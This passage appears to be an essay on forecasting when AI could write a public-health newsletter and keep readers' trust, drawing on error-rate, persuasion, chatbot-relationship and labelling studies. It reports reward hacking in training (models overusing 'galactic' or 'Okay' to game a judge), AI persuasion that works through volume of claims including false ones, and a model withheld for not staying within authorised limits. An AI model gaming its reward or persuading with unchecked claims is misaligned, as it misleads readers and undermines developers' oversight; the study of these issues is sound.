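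The choice of texts and checker can affect the measured error rate more than the choice of model. Vectara, which sells software for detecting errors in AI text, has published several rankings of models. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini-high had an error rate of 0.8% on its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which used short articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces another Vectara ranking, which uses an AI judge that has seen examples of errors labelled by people. The same model's error rate on that ranking was 12.5%, about sixteen times as high, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

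Vectara later replaced its original test with one that uses more than 7,700 longer and harder articles. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other reasoning models were above 10%. Error rates were higher on long and technical texts.

### From an error rate to a date

An invented example shows how such numbers turn into forecasts. Suppose a summary contains 30 claims, 2% of all claims are wrong, and errors are independent. The chance that a summary has no errors is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so about 45% of summaries contain at least one. (The match with the EBU and BBC figure is a coincidence.)

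Now suppose the goal is for 99% of summaries to be clean. If q is the share of claims that are wrong, then

(1 − q)³⁰ = 0.99,

which gives a q of about 0.03%. The error rate has to fall about sixtyfold, which takes roughly six halvings. The newsletter would then still contain about five faulty summaries a year. The table shows how long this and two other goals would take at different speeds.

| Goal | Claims that may be wrong | Errors halve every four months | Errors halve every year | Errors halve every three years |
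|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of summaries clean | 0.35% | 10 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 99% clean | 0.03% | 2 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| 99.9% clean | 0.003% | 3 years | 9 years | 28 years |

Counting from the end of 2026, AI summaries would reach the 99% goal around 2028, 2032 or 2044. Forecasters who agree on today's error rate and the goal could still differ by 16 years.

There is little evidence about which speed is right. The BBC ran its own audit twice, about six months apart, and the share of the AI answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. At that rate, the share would halve about every 13 months. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which implies halving about every 19 months. At those speeds, reaching the 99% goal would take between six and ten years.

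These estimates are very rough. The BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so the improvement in accuracy could easily be due to chance. It also switched ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity from paid versions to free ones, which may have hidden some progress. The share of answers with a problem also falls at a different rate from the share of claims that are wrong.

The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. With 2% of claims wrong, a summary contains 0.6 errors on average. If the errors all fell in the hardest tenth of the documents, six to a summary, 90% of summaries would already have no errors. Vectara's results suggest some clustering, since models make more errors on harder articles. If errors do cluster, a newsletter could reach the 90% goal sooner by giving the hardest papers to a person.

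### Would a second model help?

Checking tools could bring the date forward by reducing the number of errors that reach readers. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a table of test results from March 2026, lists five automatic detectors that caught between 14% and 72% of faulty answers. If the best one caught the same share of wrong claims, 28% would remain, which is equivalent to halving the errors 1.8 times. That would save about seven months if errors halve every four months, and more than five years if they halve every three years. The weakest detector would be equivalent to less than a quarter of a halving.

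False alarms limit how much an AI checker can do alone. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares AI judges with one person who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge's labels differed from that person's on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the least accurate judge's differed on up to 29%.

Suppose a checker misjudges one claim in ten, whether the claim is right or wrong. Among 1,000 claims with 20 errors, it would flag 18 of the errors along with 98 correct claims. An editor could then reread 116 claims instead of 1,000 and miss only two errors. But if a second model rewrote everything the checker flagged, it would change about five correct claims for every wrong one, and it might add new mistakes.

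Two models may also make the same mistake. All the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested were less faithful when a document contradicted their training, so one model might miss a silent correction made by another. However, the researchers gave an AI judge detailed instructions for finding these errors, and it was apparently highly reliable. A second model may therefore be most useful when an editor already knows which kind of error to look for.

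### What editors count as an error

Editors seem to weigh how serious an error is rather than allow a set error rate per claim. In the EBU and BBC audit, journalists separated significant issues from minor ones, and an error was often serious because of its consequences. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared a man who had spent 38 years in prison. The police had begun it while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who marked the answer called this materially unfair to the police and expected it to lead to a complaint.

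Small changes in wording can also be serious errors. Gemini wrote in an answer to the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, but the new law banned only selling and supplying them. Someone who read that in a health newsletter might think they would soon be committing a crime by buying one.

An answer can also fail even when all its facts are right. The guide that the EBU and BBC published with their audit lists an over-confident tone as an error, along with claims that nobody can trace to a source, and a count of wrong claims would miss both.

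An editor might accept an AI system that fell well short of the 99% goal if it made only several trivial mistakes a month and corrected them quickly. But the editor would probably reject a system that met the goal if one of its five faulty summaries a year gave a wrong dose.

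## Whether AI can keep up a relationship with readers

A newsletter can be well written and free of dangerous errors and still lose its subscribers. To keep them, an AI author would have to handle single exchanges well, such as a reply to a worried reader, and sustain contact for months or years. Readers would also have to accept it once they knew it was a machine. Frey and Osborne originally treated social intelligence as one obstacle to automation, but AI could meet any one of these three requirements and fail the others.

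### A few minutes with a stranger

AI can already pass for a person in a short chat. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, Llama 3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, in 23%.

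GPT-4.5 did this well only with detailed instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When Jones and Bergen told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of its games. Most interrogators made small talk. The few who said something strange, or typed commands meant to override the model's instructions, guessed right more often. The typical game was also only eight messages long, which made it a much easier test than the two-hour interviews in Kapor and Kurzweil's bet.

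*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that the test would be harder for a model in Finnish, but the judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Because there were only 36 games, the judges' true success rate could still be as high as about 64%.

Persuasion is closer to the work of a public health columnist, who wants some readers to get a vaccine or stop taking a useless supplement. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or AI. The table shows how much more their agreement rose than that of people who had chatted with AI about something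 unrelated.

| Persuader | Extra rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human typing speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

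In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average gift by 21p, while talking to a canvasser whose firm used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7p.

AI seems to have won by giving people more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

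A columnist couldn't safely use this method. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were barely more likely to suspect a conversation partner of making things up when more of the claims were wrong. Mistakes may not matter in a 14-minute chat with a stranger, but a newsletter's readers have months to discover them.

The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. A columnist who has written for the same readers for ten years is such a person.

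### A month with a chatbot

In one of the largest experiments on repeated contact with a chatbot, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

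By the end of the month-long study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less with other people. The chatbot may not have caused either change, because there was no group without one for comparison and the time of year could explain both. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers didn't control how long people talked, so those whose month was going badly may have talked more.

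The most useful figure for a newsletter is the time people spent. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the five-minute minimum, and the text users averaged only 4.4. Because people had agreed to the minimum, we can learn little from these averages about whether they liked the AI.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined how people's feelings about a chatbot change as they get to know it. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal calculations. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, confided in people and claimed to have feelings. Each of 2,028 British adults was assigned one version and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four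 weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They found both about equally helpful throughout.

People grew more attached to the chatbot even as its appeal faded. Over the weeks, they felt less understood but became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. The warm versions did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health.

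Blind tests of AI writing mostly record first impressions, and this experiment shows that those can be misleading. If a publisher tried several AI columnists for one issue and kept the most charming, it might keep the one readers would tire of first.

More surprisingly, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found it. They clearly noticed the feature, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among participants whose chatbot lacked it. The lack of lasting memory, which sceptics such as LeCun see as a major weakness of LLMs, may therefore matter less to readers than those sceptics suppose. But a month is little time for readers to notice an author contradicting herself.

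### A year later

Longer studies have mostly followed people who chose to use AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 331 still used it and 108 had stopped.

Of the original users who completed the second survey, 75% were still using the service. The other 743 didn't complete it, so retention among all the original users could be anywhere from 28%, if all 743 had stopped, to 91%, if none had. Even the people who stayed may not have kept up a relationship with the same character, because the service lets them talk to many.

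People who used chatbots most intensively at the start were the most likely to keep using them, while those who used them mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to continue. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, apparently because heavy users spent less time with other people in person. But unhappiness or a lack of company could have led to the heavy use, since this wasn't an experiment.

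Few studies compare chatbots with human company, and their results conflict. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes another in which daily texting with a randomly assigned peer helped more than a chatbot did. But those participants had briefly met their peer in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

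A company can also replace the model behind a user's AI companion, a kind of loss that newsletter subscribers rarely face. *CoMPASS* cites work on people who grieved when this happened. A publisher with an AI columnist could lose the columnist's familiar voice whenever the developer retired a model.

### Trust that someone has earned

These researchers measured loneliness, dependence, well-being and time spent, but not whether people trusted a chatbot because it had a record of being right. Most of the newsletter writer's readers don't subscribe for company, so a change in their loneliness would be a poor measure of how well she does her job.

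Four weeks is also too short to earn this kind of trust. Suppose each reader can check one claim in every weekly issue, and one author gets 98% of claims right while another gets 90%.

- After four issues, 92% of the first author's readers have found no mistake, but neither have 66% of the second author's.
- After a year, 35% of the first author's readers have still found none, compared with 0.4% of the second author's.

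Most of the second author's readers would therefore finish a month-long trial with no reason to distrust her. A useful trial would have to follow the same readers for at least a year, record every error and correction, and count how many renewed.

### When people know it is a machine

In the Turing test and persuasion experiments, people didn't know which partner was AI. Researchers can measure the effect of knowing by giving people the same text with different labels.

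Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how authorship labels affect people's responses to supportive messages written by AI. The research included nine studies and 6,282 people, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*. Participants rated the messages as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a person, and the difference came mainly from messages that shared feelings or expressed care. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that the person named as the author had used AI. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get one from a chatbot immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

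But people will still rate a labelled AI message above a human one if its text is better by more points (q) than the label takes away (c).

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a painful situation, such as a father's sudden death, and pick a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labelled "human" and "AI". In the first three of the four studies, people chose the human deck between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by almost a full point on a seven-point scale when students had written the human replies. The gap was only about 0.2 points when the human replies had been selected for quality, including some by trained crisis responders.

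People judging replies to someone else can favour AI even more. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that these judges preferred AI's replies even when they knew whether an AI or a person had written each one.

For a newsletter, whether people choose to read an AI writer probably matters more than how highly they rate its writing, because most people decide whether to subscribe before they have read many issues. An AI columnist could therefore have few readers even if everyone who tried it liked it.

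Labels can also reduce trust in news, though the wording matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compares short and detailed notices about a newsroom's use of AI. According to Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, the detailed notices lowered trust and the one-line labels didn't, although the short labels left some readers searching the text for signs of AI. The experiment had only 34 readers, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a much better sample of the British public, found that a label made people think an article was less accurate but had few wider effects.

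*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* also describes an earlier study in which readers judged articles labelled as AI-generated to be accurate and fair but still trusted them less. If that result holds generally, developers could fix the errors in summaries and still not win readers' trust.

### Is the penalty shrinking?

Nobody seems to have repeated the same labelling experiment over several years, so there is no reliable trend. Putting the existing results in date order would prove little, because the experiments used different kinds of text, labels and participants.

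The penalty may shrink. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI, but the drop was smaller among people with a positive view of AI. The average penalty should therefore fall if more people come to like AI, and rise if more become hostile to it.

Some experiments have found no penalty, but they are easy to misread. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, found that a basic AI label made no measurable difference to what people thought of a chatbot. They may well have already known it was AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers trusted AI-edited posts as much as human-written ones, although the AI-edited posts had no label. This shows that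 the editing itself didn't put readers off, but it doesn't show whether they would accept it if they knew.

The penalty for text labeled as AI-written could also shrink because people stop believing labels that say a person wrote it. Anat Perry warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere if people assume AI writes all of them. A forecaster who looked only at the gap between the two labels could then mistake falling trust in human authors for growing acceptance of machines.

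Honest labels might help once suspicion is widespread. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that readers speculated about the author of unlabeled research abstracts, and that adding a label ended the speculation and increased trust. Abstracts written entirely by AI still scored lowest. So the newsletter writer might gain by disclosing that AI edits her prose, but an equally honest label might not help a fully automated rival.

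### Do readers need someone who can be held to account?

Some journalists think a relationship with readers requires a person. In CJR's *How We're Using AI* (2025), the reporter Emilia David says she uses ChatGPT to summarise research papers but won't let it write for her because "people deserve to hear news from other people". Khari Johnson, another reporter, worries that writing with AI could damage readers' trust, since his byline is on the story.

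The best argument for this view is that a columnist, unlike an LLM, can lose her career for publishing a wrong dose, so her readers have some reason to believe she checked it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* argues similarly that a system can acknowledge a patient's distress in suitable words, but patients still need an identifiable professional who is responsible for clinical advice.

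However, the accountable person doesn't have to be the author. The Economist prints most of its articles without bylines, and readers rely on the publication to check its articles and correct errors. A publisher could also check and correct an AI's column, and promise to pay for any harm its errors caused. The relationship would still depend on people, but not on a human writer.

The opposing view is that familiarity and usefulness are enough. Wenger and colleagues describe one version, in which support matters if the person receiving it feels cared for, whatever its source. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes a long-term study that fits this view, in which users came to trust a chatbot more over time and felt that it knew them. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* gives a philosophical argument that people's attitudes don't determine what is valuable. Someone who distrusts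 psychologists might still benefit from therapy, and attitudes to AI could change.

People can be wrong about what is useful to them, which weakens this view. Participants in the Kirk study grew more attached to chatbots that had no measurable benefit for their health, and participants in the Hackenburg study felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So for a health newsletter, usefulness would have to mean that readers end up better informed, which someone would need to check independently.

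The two sides disagree mainly about why readers value a human author. Some readers may see a human author as a sign of care and accuracy, and an AI's long public record of being right could eventually replace that sign. Others may value having a human author for its own sake, and no improvement in AI would win them over. A publisher could test this by offering two groups the same column, labelled as AI-written, and giving only one group the column's error record and a promise of compensation for errors. If the label stopped mattering to that group, most of its members probably cared more about having a guarantee than about having a human author.

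Until someone runs that test, Rubin and colleagues' results are the best clue. Labeling a message as human-written mattered most when the message expressed care or shared feeling, so readers may accept an AI's explanation of a vaccine trial long before they accept its reply to a letter about a dying parent.

### What a forecast would have to predict

Each position implies a different milestone, and some of the milestones have little to do with how capable AI is.

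| Standard | What has to happen | What the date mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Readers needn't know | AI keeps its readers while they think the author is human | Writing, accuracy and secrecy |
| Familiarity and usefulness are enough | Readers who know the author is AI renew as often as a human writer's readers do | AI's record and readers' attitudes |
| Someone must be accountable | As above, with a publisher or other body answerable for errors | The law, insurers and publishers |
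| The author must be a person | Nothing a machine does can count | No date is possible |

AI might meet the first standard soonest, but the secret would be hard to keep. If there is a 10% chance each year that readers find out the author is an AI, the chance of keeping the secret for five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Readers who felt deceived might then leave, even if they would have accepted an openly AI author from the start.

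Under the second standard, a five-year trial that began in 2027 couldn't succeed before 2032, however good the model was. Under the third, the forecast would depend more on liability law than on LLMs. Someone who holds the fourth could accept AI Impacts' 2042 date for all human tasks and still say that a machine will never do this job, because that date doesn't account for any advantage of being human.

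Forecasters also have to specify which readers count. In Wenger and colleagues' first study, 25% of people chose the AI deck most of the time and 61% chose the human one. A new AI newsletter could build an audience from people like the 25%, but one that took over an existing columnist's subscribers would also have to keep people like the 61%.

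## Why these dates are hard to predict

The forecasts differ partly because researchers word the questions and combine the answers differently. Even if everyone agreed on one question, forecasters would still have to guess how fast machines will improve at something nobody knows how to score, for readers whose tastes are changing. Some of these difficulties tend to make the predicted dates too early or too late, while others only widen the range of reasonable guesses.

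### No score to extrapolate

Chess players and chess programs can both be given ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A 2020 research agenda, also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*, describes how forecasters plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake human experts. Nobody can do this for newsletters, because there is no accepted scale for how good they are.

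The lack of a score also affects how fast models improve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training LLMs, explains that for many tasks the right method is hard to demonstrate but the answer is easy to check. In such cases, a developer can let the model try its own methods, check the results with a program, and train the model to make the successful attempts more likely.

In a common version of this training, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

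advantage = its reward − the average reward of all the attempts.

Suppose a model tries a maths problem 16 times and gets it right four times. Under the simple rule in *Writing-Zero* (2025), a right answer scores 1 and any other answer scores −1, so the average is −0.5. An attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, which is 1.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Training then makes the model more likely to work as it did in the four right attempts and less likely to work as it did in the other twelve. Nobody has to read the answers, so a developer can repeat this on a huge scale.

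No program can check whether a column is good in this way, and practice on checkable problems doesn't seem to help much with open-ended ones. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two models that practised on checkable answers scored 30 and 35 on a test of open-ended requests, and another with 46 times as many practice questions also scored about 30. A model that practised on chat requests, with a learned judge scoring its answers, got 61.

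Writing can't be checked the way answers in maths and coding can, so forecasters who assume it will improve as fast will probably give dates that are too early. But if developers find a good substitute for that check, prose could improve quickly, and forecasts that treat the problem as permanent will be too late.

### AI judges of writing

The usual substitute is a reward model, a second AI model that learns from pairs of texts which ones people prefer. It gives each text a score, r, and developers adjust it until the scores fit people's choices as well as possible under the formula

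P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If text A scores one point more than text B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Training then adjusts the writing model so that its texts score higher.

These judges are often poor. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of texts of similar length and accuracy, where trained readers had found one text more creative. Standard reward models chose that text 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. One model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but two others of the same kind scored only 50% to 63%.

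Training on stories helps AI models judge them. *LitBench* (2025) found that small judges trained on readers' votes from a Reddit writing forum did better than the best general-purpose model. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to pick the preferred story out of four, where guessing would get 25% right. The best existing judge got 66.3%, and a new one trained for the task got 75.0%. However, AI models chose many of the "preferred" stories, and people only checked the choices afterwards.

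Disagreement between readers limits how accurate any judge can be. On everyday requests with no right answer, none of the reward models in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) exceeded 70% accuracy. If seven in ten readers prefer one of two columns, a judge that always picks that column is right 70% of the time, and it can't do better without knowing who is reading.

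A fairly accurate judge can also be bad to train on, because a model trained on its scores will learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Baldo and colleagues trained a model on the scores of a short-story judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the model's score on a separate writing test peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all the model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

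Baldo and colleagues then used another model to detect and penalise such habits during training. The score on the separate test peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem, though that test only estimates quality.

They saw something similar when they trained a model to counsel patients, which is closer to keeping up a relationship. The judge had learned from psychologists' preferences. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A patient probably wouldn't mind this once, but might well by the tenth session.

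Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, made a more ambitious attempt to build a judge that recognises expert prose. They took a set of good research papers, removed one section from each, and had AI write a replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the AI version over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With AI-written scoring criteria, or rubrics, the AI version scored higher every time. Training a model on such scores would make its faults worse.

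Li and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, aiming to make the human-written section score higher than the AI-written one. On five papers kept out of training, the human-written sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead. The first rubrics rewarded sections that tried to restate the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded concision and careful selection.

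Li and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the new rubrics. It scored 9.6 on a scale where the human original scored 10, ahead of the leading models they compared it with. This result is less impressive because two of the three sets of rubrics used to score the model were also used to train it. The researchers say a small test with human experts confirmed the gains.

The method assumes that the human text is better, so the rubrics may partly reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. It also stops improving the model once it can't find a gap between the model's writing and the experts'. It could therefore bring a model up to a professional standard, which is enough for the newsletter, but it offers no clear way to go further.

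Better judges of prose could bring the date for good prose forward by years but hardly change the date for keeping readers, because nothing comparable exists for judging readers' trust.

### Readers may learn to recognise AI prose

The results of blind tests could soon be out of date if AI writing has recognisable habits and readers tire of them.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver. The paper also gave models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar each model's answers to the same request were, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

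Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will be similar anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the Jiang study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of their similarity. But without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how much of the rest is peculiar to AI.

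Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the models' metaphors about time involved a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt made answers more varied. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett (2026) made the missing comparison with people and found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were much more alike than people's.

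A human columnist repeats herself too, but readers also see a popular model's phrases in other newsletters, emails and advertisements, so some may be bored with its style before they subscribe.

Some people already recognise this style very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed 300 articles, half of them AI-written, to five people who often used LLMs for writing. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. Four people with little or no experience of writing with LLMs did little better than chance on a set of 60 articles, although they felt confident. The experienced readers noticed words that AI overuses, such as "crucial", and habits such as writing "notes" where a journalist would write "says".

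Even experienced readers can struggle to recognize a new model's writing. One of the five readers identified only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model released during the study, and none of those the researchers had asked it to disguise. The study used models from 2024, so the same readers might do worse with newer models.

It is unclear whether ordinary readers will become this good at recognising AI text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no significant link between how often people used LLMs and how well they recognised AI text. The skill may require experience of writing and editing with LLMs. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%, although that experiment used the much older GPT-3. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) suggests that seeing a mixture of human and AI content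 online may even make AI text seem more human.

Dates based on today's blind tests are too early if readers learn to recognise AI prose and like it less, and may be too late if readers get used to it. The first seems more likely for a weekly newsletter, because subscribers see the same author's habits repeatedly. The warm chatbots in the Kirk experiment lost much of their appeal within a month, but nobody seems to have followed readers of AI prose for long enough to know which happens.

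### Relationships outlast models

Developers replace their models within months, while a trial of whether readers stay with an author takes years. If a developer released a new model every six months, ten would appear during a five-year trial. The publisher running the trial could keep the original model and end up with evidence about an obsolete system, or switch to each new model and learn whether readers stay with a changing series of authors rather than with a single author.

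The time long-term studies take can distort forecasts in both directions. Published studies tested old models, so forecasters who rely on them may expect AI to become capable later than it will. Forecasters will also expect proof too early if they forget to add the time for a trial. They could avoid much of this error by giving one date for when a model could keep its readers and another for when someone will have shown that it can.

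### The pace of AI research

AI could speed up its own development by taking over more of the research, but agents still seem to need people to decide what is worth doing. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues had an AI agent design tests for other AI systems. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the test the agent designed alone, so that test was too easy to be very informative. When a person gave the agent detailed directions and chose its sources, Claude scored 66 on one test and 84 on another.

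Li and colleagues point out that agents have succeeded more clearly on tasks with a fixed score to work towards. Automated research may therefore speed up progress in maths and coding first and in prose later, so faster progress in AI overall wouldn't bring every date forward equally.

Research could also slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios (2026) in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The next month it announced a wider pause with no fixed end. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

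A single two-week pause would hardly change a forecast measured in years, but repeated or much longer pauses would. Suppose a system that could write the newsletter needs six more years of research at the current pace, followed by a five-year trial with readers, or 11 years in all. If research went twice as fast, the total would fall only to eight years, because the trial would still take five. If pauses took up three months of every year, the research would take eight years and the total would rise to 13.

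A company's decision to withhold a model affects some forecasts more than others. An unreleased model could still meet AI Impacts' milestones, but not the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which requires a commercially available system.

Forecasts also treat possible disruptions differently. AI Impacts rules out major disruptions to science only in its question about all tasks, and doesn't specify whether a long safety pause would count as one. Frey and Osborne ruled out major breakthroughs. A date on Metaculus should account for pauses, new laws and breakthroughs according to how likely the forecaster thinks they are.

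For these complete forecasts, uncertainty about the pace mainly widens the range. A forecast that excludes slowdowns will tend to look too early if quoted without that condition, and one that excludes breakthroughs will tend to look too late.

### What past predictions show about experts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala summarise research finding that experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task, can break it into parts and soon find out whether they were right. Experts do badly on unique problems, especially ones that involve behaviour. Predicting when readers will trust a machine has almost all the features that make expert judgment unreliable.

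Armstrong and Sotala also examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions often differed by 50 years. About a third put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is convenient for predictors because it is close enough to make their work seem important but far enough away that they may have retired by then. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against the popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save their own lives.

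The paper became known for mistakenly finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the two had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the original finding.

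Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but clearly differ. The difference doesn't show which group is more accurate, but AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* gives reasons to think experts' dates are too early. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, which may shift experts' forecasts by decades. Early dates are also more likely to appear in public.

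Recent forecasts of test scores have erred the other way, so the direction of the bias may depend on what experts are forecasting. For the newsletter, this suggests that early dates for readers' trust deserve more suspicion than early dates for competent prose.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that experts usually did worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Drawing on his work, Armstrong and Sotala prefer experts who stay close to the evidence and make clear predictions that others can check.

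They also distinguish progress that takes hard work from progress that needs a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long hard work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Improving the rubrics for good prose seems to require mostly hard work. Finding a quick and accurate measure of readers' trust may need a new idea, so the range of predicted dates for earning that trust should be wider.

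### What shorter forecasts can add

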